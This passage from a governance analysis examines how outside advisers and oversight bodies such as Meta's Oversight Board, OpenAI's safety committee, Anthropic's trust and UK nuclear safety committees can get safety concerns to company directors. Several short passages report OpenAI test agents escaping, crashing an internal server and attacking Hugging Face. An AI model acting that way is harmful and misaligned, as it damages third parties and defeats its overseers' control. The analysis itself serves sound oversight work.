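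Meta is still the only contributor to the Oversight Board's trust. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* (May 2026), Carozza, one of the board's co-chairs, announced more money to secure operations through 2028 but did not give the amount. The money will go into the trust, which is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take it back.

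Irrevocable funding protects only money already transferred. Quartz, citing Engadget, reported that Meta had transferred only part of the funds for 2028 while talks about the Oversight Board's future continued. Although no member can be removed over a single ruling, all of them could lose their seats if Meta declines to pay after 2028. Owono says that dependence on Meta has not compromised the board's independence, though she would prefer a fund that the whole industry pays into. She has publicly denounced Meta's retreat from content moderation, which is decent evidence that members feel free to speak, but weaker evidence of how they will act collectively in the year before the money runs out.

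Independence on this scale is expensive. The Oversight Board issued its first decisions in January 2021 and had issued a little over 200 by July 2026, about 37 a year. At $30 million a year, that is roughly $800,000 per decision, although the money also pays for policy work.

#### Which decisions bind Meta

When the Oversight Board decides that a post should stay up or come down, Meta has to comply unless doing so could break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta can reject but has to respond to publicly. Meta can also ask the board for a broader policy opinion, which is advisory too.

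Two cases from September 2026 show that the Oversight Board can order Meta to remove content but can only recommend changes to its policies. One concerned an AI-generated video of a Scottish politician making remarks about refugees, though there was no public record of the remarks. The other concerned a video ridiculing a health campaigner. The board ordered both videos removed, and Meta agreed to comply within seven days, according to The Standard's *Oversight Board blasts 'inadequate' Meta safeguards for AI deepfakes*. The board also called Meta's policies on such material "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and made recommendations, to which Meta had 60 days to respond. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* notes that Meta had made few changes to its AI labels and had not agreed to many earlier recommendations about them.

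Meta therefore has to comply with a decision about two videos but may refuse to change the policy that will govern millions more. This makes commercial sense, since removing two videos costs almost nothing. It also means that Meta has never had to show whether it would honour an expensive binding decision.

The overall record looks better. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 recommendations that Meta had responded to by the end of 2025. If the Oversight Board's reported 75 percent adoption rate applies to all 326, Meta turned down or has yet to adopt about 80. One success is that Meta now gives users more specific notice when it removes a post because a government reported it as illegal. Turner reports that over a year the notification rate rose by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram.

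But the average weights every recommendation equally and counts partial adoption as adoption. A company could accept a hundred requests for clearer notices, refuse a handful that would drive users away, and still report a high rate. The dispute over AI labels suggests that breaking the figure down by subject would be useful.

#### Cross-check

The Oversight Board's secure terms and separate funding did not give it reliable information. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that a Facebook programme called cross-check treated millions of prominent accounts more leniently than ordinary ones, and exempted some from the rules altogether.

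In 2021 the Oversight Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. Its members asked the company 46 questions. Facebook declined to answer seven and answered two only in part. It did not mention its cross-check programme when it referred the case. After the members recommended that it explain the programme, Facebook told them that cross-check affected only a small number of decisions. In October 2021 the Oversight Board complained publicly that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming", and the company conceded that its phrasing could mislead.

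The complaint had some effect. Facebook (now Meta) asked the Oversight Board for a full policy opinion on cross-check, which the board published in December 2022 with 32 recommendations. The board concluded that the programme seemed to serve Meta's business interests more directly than its human rights commitments. In March 2023 Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the recommendations fully or partly.

The members were independent enough to accuse their only funder of misleading them, and the accusation led to a proper investigation. But they could not discover the problem themselves and relied on leaked documents and a newspaper. This weakness would matter at least as much at an AI company. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that an independent body without guaranteed access to models can evaluate only what a company lets it see. DeepMind's unpaid reviewers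 had a much smaller budget and weaker legal protection than these members, but they could send security analysts into the data centre.

#### What scholars object to

Some academic critics think the Oversight Board gives Meta more credibility than it deserves. They have argued that the board avoids controversial decisions, has not made clear its general approach to content moderation, and uses poor measures of its own success.

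Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, has argued that a platform's most important choices are about systems, such as how its software ranks and flags posts, and that courtlike rulings on single posts do little to control them. There are only a few dozen rulings a year, while people upload billions of posts each day. The usual reply is that a supreme court also hears few cases but influences many others through precedent. The comparison only partly works, because lower courts have to follow precedent, while Meta decides for itself how far to apply a ruling to similar posts.

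On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026) discussed whether such a selective body could oversee AI at all. Kate Klonick is a legal scholar who has studied the Oversight Board from its beginnings, and Kenji Yoshino sits on it. According to Lawfare, which publishes the podcast, they also discussed whether private oversight adds to democratic regulation or merely gives corporate power a new source of legitimacy. Private oversight can do either, but if a government postpones a law because a company has appointed a respected panel, the panel has probably made things worse, however honest its members are.

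### The case for similar bodies at AI companies

In 2026 several members of the Oversight Board urged AI companies to set up similar bodies. They know from experience how such a body works day to day, but their own institution has a direct interest in the companies' decision, because it has sought work with AI companies and its funding is secured only through 2028. Taking on that work would require changes to the Board's legal documents, and Quartz reported in May that Meta had not moved forward with those changes.

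Yoshino and Lemos made the most detailed proposal in July. They want bodies that make specific decisions and publish their reasons. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms, and a company could remove them only for cause. Funding would be irrevocable, and the body would control its own membership. It would judge the company by standards the company cannot change for its convenience, such as a published charter or international human rights law. Yoshino and Lemos concede that the Oversight Board is "far from perfect", and that moderating content is different from governing AI.

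Suzanne Nossel, another member, has focused on the rules that an AI company writes for its own model. Her *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* calls Anthropic's long published "constitution", which describes how Claude should behave, "simultaneously heartening, earnest and deeply alarming". According to her colleagues' summary, she argues that nobody outside Anthropic can enforce it and that it recognises no rights for Claude's users. In September, *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026) drew on her experience at the Oversight Board to assess what oversight of AI would need. The title refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors bind him so that he could not steer towards the sirens; a company that wants to be believed likewise has to accept limits that it cannot undo when it is tempted.

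The campaign continued through the autumn. On 1 October, the Oversight Board's open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), responded to the developers' own statements that AI needs outside scrutiny. A week after Anthropic announced its new terms for METR, Board co-chair Aswad (2026) questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether the company's approach would produce meaningful oversight.

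Parts of the model would transfer quite easily. Users could appeal when a company closes their account or its chatbot refuses a legitimate request, and an outside body could rule on selected cases under the company's published principles. These disputes resemble Meta's, and a wrong decision would do limited damage. OpenAI's adult mode would have been a reasonable subject for a public policy opinion, with a deadline for the company's reply.

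It is much harder to see how binding decisions would work for the release of a powerful model. Delaying a release could cost a company billions of dollars, and a mistaken approval could be impossible to reverse. The reviewers would need technical staff and up-to-date test results, and Meta's experience with cross-check gives no reason to assume a company would volunteer the most important results. Cases also normally begin after something has happened. Owono recognises this and says a body for AI must have the mandate and resources to anticipate risks. She also proposes letting the Oversight Board present its annual report directly to Meta's board of directors, which would be easy to try and would not require Meta to give up any power.

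Yoshino and Lemos are right that the protections for members would suit almost any body. An advisory board with no binding powers would still benefit from fixed terms and prepaid funding. Companies that find a private court too big a step could adopt these protections first.

### Laws on who may review AI companies

Every safeguard so far depends on the company agreeing to it. Legislators in Illinois (SB 315) and California (SB 813 and AB 1405) have tried to reduce companies' control over choosing or vetting reviewers.

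The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations that could certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and given the public a way to report misconduct by auditors.

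SB 813 is one of several proposals under which the state sets safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations to check them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a group that promotes such organisations, argues that competition would keep the science of testing up to date. He wrote *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* after the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss the heads of independent federal agencies at will. He would leave political decisions to the government and have accredited private testers establish the facts, and testers would lose their accreditation if they lost their independence.

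Gujarat had a very similar licensing system before the experiment. The state certified auditors and could strike them off, but the factories chose and paid them, and the auditors competed for business partly by charging too little to do the work. Certification can keep out incompetent reviewers, but it does much less to stop a competent one from misreporting to keep a client, because the state can't punish a false report until someone notices it. A licensing law would be stronger if the state also assigned the verifier, or if developers paid into a common pool and a second body repeated some of the tests.

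AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also objects to letting developers pick their auditors and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money, so it would have a good reason to investigate properly. This seems promising for ordinary harms, where insurers can learn from past claims. It is less convincing for a catastrophe, where the damage could exceed everything the insurer owns. An insurer that would go bankrupt either way has little reason to distinguish a very large loss from an even larger one.

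The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House, would embed outside evaluators in the companies that build the most advanced AI models. OpenAI supports it. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) still listed as open questions who would license the auditors and who would pay them. Bogen, a former Meta employee now at the Center for Democracy & Technology, has co-written a paper that warns of capture, in which reviewers come to serve the industry they review. She also told an interviewer that outside testers cannot change how companies behave without other tools. In Gujarat, the other tool was a regulator that fined and closed factories, and the changes to the auditors' pay would not have given the auditors that power.

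## How a concern reaches the board of directors

An AI company's nearest equivalent of Gujarat's regulator is its board of directors. If management rejects a serious warning, the advisers have to get it to the directors before the company acts, and in words that still convey how serious it is.

### The route and its weak points

Suppose an adviser believes that a company should not release a model that failed a safety test until the company has repeated the test. Her concern has to go through several people before the directors decide, and then someone has to send her an answer.

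| Step | Who can stop or soften the concern | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser records it | Colleagues who want a consensus, or company staff who write the minutes | A statement in her own words, and minutes that record dissent and votes |
| Management answers | An executive who delays, or who answers a milder question | A deadline for a written answer |
| A board committee takes it up | Whoever sets the agenda and summarises the papers | A direct line to the committee's chair |
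| The directors decide | A chief executive who presents both sides of the argument | A meeting between the advisers and the directors without management |
| The adviser hears the result | Lawyers who consider the decision confidential | Written notice of the decision and the main reasons, by a fixed date |

Softening a concern on its way to the board is probably a bigger danger than blocking it, because it can happen without anyone intending it. For example, an adviser might write that the company should not release a model until it has repeated a test. An executive might summarize this for the directors as "advisers asked for further testing", and the slide at the meeting might read "external experts consulted". Both are true, but a director who saw only the slide would have no reason to ask questions. The simplest protection is to require management to attach the adviser's original text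 to whatever it sends the directors.

Managers can reasonably object to letting advisers contact a committee chair directly. Executives who expect advisers to bypass them will share less information, and part-time directors can't settle every disagreement about a product. Advisers should therefore normally be able to contact the chair only after management has answered their concern or missed the deadline for answering. Thirty days would be enough for most matters. A missed deadline should count as a rejection, because otherwise an executive could delay a concern indefinitely by never answering it.

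Meetings without management have precedents. The New York Stock Exchange requires the audit committees of listed companies to meet their outside auditors separately from management, and BP arranged for an independent expert to report to its directors after a refinery explosion. The directors should still hear management's side, but the adviser shouldn't have to criticise an executive's plan in front of that executive.

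Companies can easily forget to tell an adviser what the directors decided about her concern. If she never hears, she can't tell whether they considered it and disagreed or never saw it. She needs to know which before she resigns or goes public.

### How long a concern waits

If a board committee meets every 13 weeks and a concern is equally likely to arise at any time, the wait for the next meeting averages 6.5 weeks and can be as long as 13. The chance of waiting more than four weeks is 9/13, or about 69 percent.

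Uneven spacing makes the average longer, because a concern is more likely to arise during a long gap than a short one. If the gaps between meetings are g₁, g₂ and so on, the average wait is:

(g₁² + g₂² + …) / 2(g₁ + g₂ + …)

A committee with three nine-week gaps between meetings and one 25-week gap still meets four times a year, but the average wait rises to 8.3 weeks.

A concern may also have to wait more than once. If the advisers and the directors' committee both meet quarterly, on unrelated schedules, an adviser waits 6.5 weeks on average to raise the matter. Management then has 30 days to answer, and the wait for the committee's meeting adds another 6.5 weeks on average. The total is a little over 17 weeks, which is long enough for an AI company to release a new model and start work on the next. Scheduling the committee's meeting five weeks after each advisers' meeting would cut the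 average to 11.5 weeks and still leave management its 30 days.

Quarterly meetings are much too slow for an emergency. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, used the company's own disclosures to reconstruct the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by the agents to a test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The attack began on 11 July, two weeks after the first of these warnings. If a board meets quarterly, the chance that a meeting falls within a particular two-week period is about 15 percent.

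Advisers therefore need an urgent route as well. A workable rule might let any two of them write directly to the committee's chair if the company is about to do something, before the next meeting, that would be hard to undo. The chair would have to reply within a few days. Requiring two members would discourage false alarms without giving the majority a veto. A more ambitious rule would also make the company wait for the chair's reply, though many companies would refuse to let part-time outsiders delay a release even for a week. An urgent route would have helped in June only if somebody who understood the warnings had told the advisers about them.

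### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has two boards of directors. One governs the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and the other governs OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) that builds and sells the models. The Foundation controls the company because it can appoint and remove the company's directors. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, so its members don't answer to the company's shareholders.

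This arrangement dates from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the restructuring, but agreed not to in return for commitments. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded these in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a largely matching set.

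Under these commitments, the committee oversees how OpenAI handles safety and security when it develops and releases models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the company was to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the company. But he may attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive.

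The company's own directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. This should help anyone who brings them a warning, because a director can't properly reply that a delay would cost too much. A director can still argue that the risk is small, or that falling behind less careful competitors would harm the mission.

#### How the committee has used its power

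In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said that many other times, its requests for information or more data before its final review had also caused a delay, and that there had been no pushback. The circumstances aren't public, so it is hard to tell whether these were major disagreements or short postponements. But the testimony is encouraging for advisers, because it suggests that a good question passed to the right director can delay a release without a vote.

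The committee may not have enough help to find those questions itself. In November 2025, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee if it could hire staff (Fortune, 2025). Ten months later, Not For Private Gain, with Calvin among the signatories, found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for grant-making. All the committee's members are part-time. The critics have called the restructuring a major loss for the public, so they have an interest in finding fault, but OpenAI could easily answer them by publishing the number of staff and the contract that contains the approval right.

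It is also not public whether the committee knew about the agents' earlier escapes before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. If nobody told the committee in June, its power to halt a release would have made no difference. The models involved were also in testing rather than on sale. The commitments cover development as well as release, but OpenAI hasn't published its definition of a safety and security decision. Under a narrow definition, many internal tests might not reach the committee.

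Taking a concern from the company's board to the Foundation's may also mean presenting it twice to nearly the same people. In early September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board.

#### Paul Christiano's appointment

Later that month, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board of directors and the Safety and Security Committee, and attend meetings of the company's directors as a non-voting observer. Christiano led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

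In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, but stressed that these were subjective estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that people should judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

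A technical warning is more likely to reach the directors intact if one of them can understand it without management's explanation. Christiano is a director who can, and he has said publicly that the danger is serious. But one expert can't replace a staff, and he can act only on the information he receives.

The Foundation had until late October 2026 to have a second director, besides Kolter, who did not sit on the company's board of directors. Christiano's appointment also meets this requirement as Delaware worded it. California's memorandum refers to "one current" director of the nonprofit, which could mean someone who was already serving in October 2025. But his appointment does reduce the overlap between the two boards, which was presumably the memorandum's purpose.

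### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

An adviser to Anthropic might send a warning to the directors' safety and risk committee or to the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who can appoint and remove a majority of the directors. In principle, the trustees are the better recipients of a complaint that the directors have ignored a danger.

The trustees can't order Anthropic to hold back a model. They can replace directors, but this takes time and causes a public upheaval, so they would probably not do it over one disputed release. They could ask questions, and directors who owe their seats to the trust would have good reason to answer. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens. In July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos described the trust as operating in "near-total opacity". Its governing agreement was not public, the trustees served terms of only one year, and shareholders could still override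 the trust using powers that outsiders barely understood.

Anthropic has said that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. This override might be a sensible precaution against trustees who behave badly, but shareholders could also use it to remove trustees who insist on an expensive delay. An outsider would need to know the required majority and who holds the shares to judge how likely that is. The trustees' short terms are less worrying if, as Anthropic has described, the trustees elect their own successors, because the company then doesn't decide who stays.

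### Do advisers have a right to be heard?

No published document gives an external advisory board at OpenAI or Anthropic the right to address the directors. A private contract might grant this right, though a company would have little reason to hide it.

The stated role of OpenAI's Expert Council is to advise the company. The attorneys general's conditions give Kolter the right to attend directors' meetings and require members of one of the Foundation's committees to be available to California's attorney general twice a year, but they don't mention outside advisers. In 2025, Anthropic set up an Economic Advisory Council and a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council to advise the company. Neither has a published right to put a concern to the directors or the trustees.

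OpenAI could fix this by adding a sentence to the document that defines the Safety and Security Committee's authority. That would be a better place than the advisers' contracts, because the Foundation has to give California's attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Management could drop a right in a contract at the next renewal without anyone outside noticing.

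### What a warning means for the directors' liability

Delaware's courts developed the duty of oversight as part of directors' duty of loyalty. This duty may give directors legal reasons to welcome a written warning and also give their lawyers legal reasons to keep it from them.

The duty goes back to *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after federal investigations into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The judge approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing important information to them. Delaware's Supreme Court later said that directors are liable if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring signs of trouble. Both failures require bad faith. Delaware lets a company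 shield its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

Shareholders rarely win such cases, and the judge in *Caremark* warned that this was possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on. Two later cases got further, and each involved a product that had killed people.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries after listeria in its ice cream killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the minutes of board meetings contained no sign that anyone had told the directors. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety is "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream.

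*Boeing* (2021) followed the crashes of two 737 MAX airliners, which killed 346 people. According to the complaint, Boeing's directors had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and employees had no way to bring safety concerns to the board. The judge allowed the case to continue on both kinds of breach, because the complaint also alleged that the directors had treated the first crash as a public-relations problem rather than a warning about the aircraft. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to appoint an ombudsman for employees' safety concerns. Neither case went to trial, so no court found that either company's directors had acted in bad faith.

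#### The push towards action

An expert adviser's letter predicting a specific harm would be strong evidence that the directors knew of the danger. If they ignored it and the harm occurred, shareholders would quote the letter in a lawsuit. But directors can protect themselves by questioning management, asking for another test and recording their reasons, even if they then reject the advice and approve the release. Courts don't require directors to be right, so one who takes a warning seriously is usually in a stronger legal position than one who never received it.

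Safety is at least as central to a developer of powerful AI as food safety is to an ice-cream maker, and a Delaware judge would quite likely accept the comparison. If so, a company that gives its advisers a route to the directors is also building part of the reporting system that the courts expect.

#### The push towards filtering

A cautious lawyer might instead advise management to brief the directors orally or send a bland summary. Delaware law gives shareholders with a proper purpose a right to inspect the minutes of directors' meetings and, within limits, papers the directors received. A harsh letter in those papers could be the best evidence in a later lawsuit. Lawyers could also handle the advisers' concerns as part of a request for legal advice, hoping that privilege will keep those concerns out of court.

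Blocking every warning would be risky because, in *Marchand*, the directors' ignorance became part of the case against them. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge also held that executives have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting signs of trouble upwards. An executive who withholds a warning in bad faith can therefore be liable too. The law does much less to prevent warnings from being softened. If a warning were reduced to "Advisers asked for further testing", most lawyers would be satisfied that the directors had been told something, and a shareholder would struggle to prove that the writer meant to deceive anyone.

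Delaware's courts apply the duty mainly to breaking the law and have been reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risks. A warning that a lawful chatbot makes people lonely therefore carries less legal force than a warning that the company is breaking a safety law. In California, a safety concern can also be a legal one, because a large developer must publish a safety framework and can face penalties for not following it. An adviser who thinks a release would breach the framework should quote the passage, because directors would find a possible breach of the law much harder to dismiss as a difference of opinion.

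OpenAI's committee is a special case because its members serve a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. Delaware's attorney general represents the people the nonprofit exists to benefit, in OpenAI's case all of humanity. The attorney general might therefore be more interested than any investor would be in a warning the committee ignored.

### The letter from three dismissed researchers

In October 2026 Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI, tried to reach the company's directors about a week after it dismissed them. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

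In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that all three had oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI.

| Addressee | What it is | What is public about its powers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the Foundation's directors | It can require safeguards and halt releases |
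| Safety Advisory Group | A group of OpenAI's own staff | It assesses dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and makes recommendations to management |
| Mission Advisory Council | Unclear | Nothing beyond the description in the letter |

OpenAI hasn't published the Mission Advisory Council's membership, its mandate or what information it can see, and it isn't clear whether its members are employees, outsiders or both. The attorneys general's conditions don't mention the council, so it may be newer than the restructuring. They do mention a Mission & Strategy Committee of the Foundation's directors, but nothing public connects the two. The researchers told their readers that "every person on this email thread" understood how unusual the Hugging Face investigation had been, which suggests that the council's members knew something about it. This is weak evidence, because by then anyone who followed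 the news also knew something about it. If the council does advise on safety from outside, it is an example of an advisory body whose influence nobody can assess.

#### The accusations and OpenAI's reply

The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and let its safety staff keep working openly with outside experts. They also wanted clear written rules on how employees may deal with outside organisations. They said their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

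The two sides disagree about why OpenAI dismissed the employees. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, with nothing in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he was told that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated grounds a pretext. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. In the letter, she said that she had received access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message.

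OpenAI denied punishing anyone for speaking about safety. It said that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss employees for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed with the three recommendations.

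These replies came from the company, and there is no sign of a public reply from any of the three bodies the researchers addressed. One may have answered privately, and a committee of directors would have good reasons not to discuss three people's employment in public. But a review by the Safety and Security Committee could settle some of the dispute. The committee could check when OpenAI wrote the policies and whether staff had received them, then compare the policies with what the three researchers had sent. The dates would show whether OpenAI was making up the rules during the investigation, as the researchers claim. If the policies were clear and the breaches repeated, OpenAI could say so with more authority after someone other than management had checked.

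The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. In a statement to NPR, METR declined to comment on the dismissals. The effect on OpenAI's remaining staff is hard to see from outside, but employees who think they could be fired for talking to outsiders will probably tell advisers less.

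Balesni also wrote that he had discussed his work on agreements between companies with board members and senior executives, and had understood that senior people supported it. If that is right, he already had the informal access that many outside advisers would like, and it didn't protect him. A written right to contact the directors would at least have left less room for argument about whether he was allowed to.

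### What rules from outside require

Several outside rules now affect who must be told about safety inside an AI company. The newest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document dated 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement between Trump and six AI companies. The accord has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board of directors.

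According to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, the directors' committee would receive reports from the internal and external auditors and from the teams that operate the controls. This is a sound design for escalation, because management would find it harder to suppress a problem that all three groups had noticed. The committee would also have to make sure that the company fixes the problems they report. Advisory boards aren't among the three groups, but a company could add them without contradicting the text.

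National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord also creates no legal duty, imposes no penalties and names no agency to check compliance. It doesn't set standards for what the auditors must test either. A company could satisfy the wording with a committee that meets once a year.

#### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed. It is voluntary too, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused.

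The code's chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Signatories must decide who oversees the risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. Signatories can assign oversight to a committee of the directors, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body, such as a council or board.

A company could in principle make an outside council part of its formal oversight of risk, with assurance reports going directly to the council. The council would need much more time, staff and access than OpenAI's well-being council or DeepMind's reviewers had. A company might also choose a weak council to keep its directors out of the matter, so a regulator should probably be suspicious of any council that can't reach the directors.

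The code also encourages companies to let staff challenge decisions about risk. Signatories should tell workers every year about whistleblower protections and should not retaliate against those who report a concern.

#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, goes furthest on escalation because it requires some concerns to reach the directors. The law applies to developers of the most advanced models, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must give certain employees an anonymous way to report a danger. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

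This gives employees two of the remedies in the table above: a deadline for some kind of answer and a way to reach the directors that management can't lawfully block. Quarterly reports are too slow for an emergency, but an employee with an urgent concern can also go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority.

The law forbids retaliation for a disclosure only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. It protects reports to the authorities, the employee's superiors, and certain colleagues with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

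SB 53 does not include outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. Korbak's job made him the kind of employee the law covers, but as the law is worded, a conversation with METR would not by itself be protected, even if it concerned the dangers the law addresses. The same would apply to an engineer who confided in a member of an external advisory board. A company that wants staff to speak candidly to its advisers therefore has to promise in writing not to punish them for it.

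The law doesn't protect the advisers either, since it covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

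## Standing safety committees in nuclear power and mining

Under its licence, a British nuclear operator must have a safety committee and must tell the regulator if it intends to reject the committee's advice, whereas AI companies can usually reject their advisers' advice without telling anyone. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants through an institute they founded, and many large mining companies have agreed to let outside engineers review their most dangerous waste dams. Management can't abolish these bodies as easily as Google abolished its council, but reviewers in both industries have still missed or approved very dangerous conditions.

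### Condition 13 of the British nuclear licence

Nuclear site licences in Britain contain a standard set of conditions, and Condition 13 deals with the nuclear safety committee. ONR, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets out the text in an inspection guide from March 2026. The operator must refer four kinds of matter to the committee:

- anything that another licence condition requires the committee to consider
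- arrangements and documents that the regulator specifies, and later changes to them
- any matter on the site that affects safety and that the regulator specifies
- anything else the operator thinks the committee should consider

ONR expects operators to consult their committees on safety cases and the plant modifications that matter most for safety. An operator planning a major change therefore has to consult its committee first, whereas Axon could announce a new use for its drone without asking its advisers. The operator also asks the committee for advice on its schedule of future submissions, which lets members check for omissions.

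The committee must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the operator. Five must attend each meeting, again including an independent member. The operator sends the regulator each member's qualifications, current posts and experience, and must drop anyone the regulator objects to. Members don't count as independent if they benefit from the operator in any way beyond their committee fees, which rules out employees, directors and consultants. A retired employee can count, but not as the only independent member.

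These minimums are fairly low, since a meeting could legally have one outsider and four employees. The regulator looks for a suitable balance and has some leverage because it can refuse members.

#### What happens to rejected advice

Within 14 days of a meeting, the operator must send the regulator a full record of what the committee discussed and advised. If the operator intends to reject any of the advice, it must notify the regulator as soon as practicable and give its reasons. ONR also expects the directors or senior managers who made the decision to record their reasons in their own minutes and share them with the committee's chair, who should tell the other members.

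The regulator may learn that the operator has rejected the committee's advice before the operator acts on that decision, and can use its legal powers over the site if it thinks the committee was right. This makes the arrangement much stronger than a company's promise to answer its advisers.

However, the duty covers only advice that, if ignored, could significantly affect nuclear safety or lead to a breach of the licence. An operator can reject the committee's other comments without notifying anyone. This distinction keeps small disagreements away from the regulator, but it creates a temptation to record a serious warning as a comment. Inspectors can catch this if they read the full record carefully.

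The committee has no veto. ONR doesn't want operators to ask the committee to approve proposals, because that could undermine its advisory role. Members can still say that a safety submission is inadequate and recommend that the operator reject it. An advantage is that managers stay responsible for the decision and can't blame a mistake on the committee's approval.

An operator may also set up a quicker procedure for urgent safety proposals, if the committee has considered it and the regulator has approved it. The operator should consult as many members as it can, including an independent one where possible, and take the matter to a full meeting at the earliest opportunity. It can't use the procedure for commercial convenience. AI companies would need the same restriction, since they are more likely to skip a meeting to respond to a competitor's launch than to deal with an emergency.

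None of these rules guarantees a good committee, and ONR warns that an operator's arrangements can be in order even if its committee is not fully effective. Inspectors can also sit in on meetings, which is probably a better test than checking paperwork.

### Peer inspection in the United States

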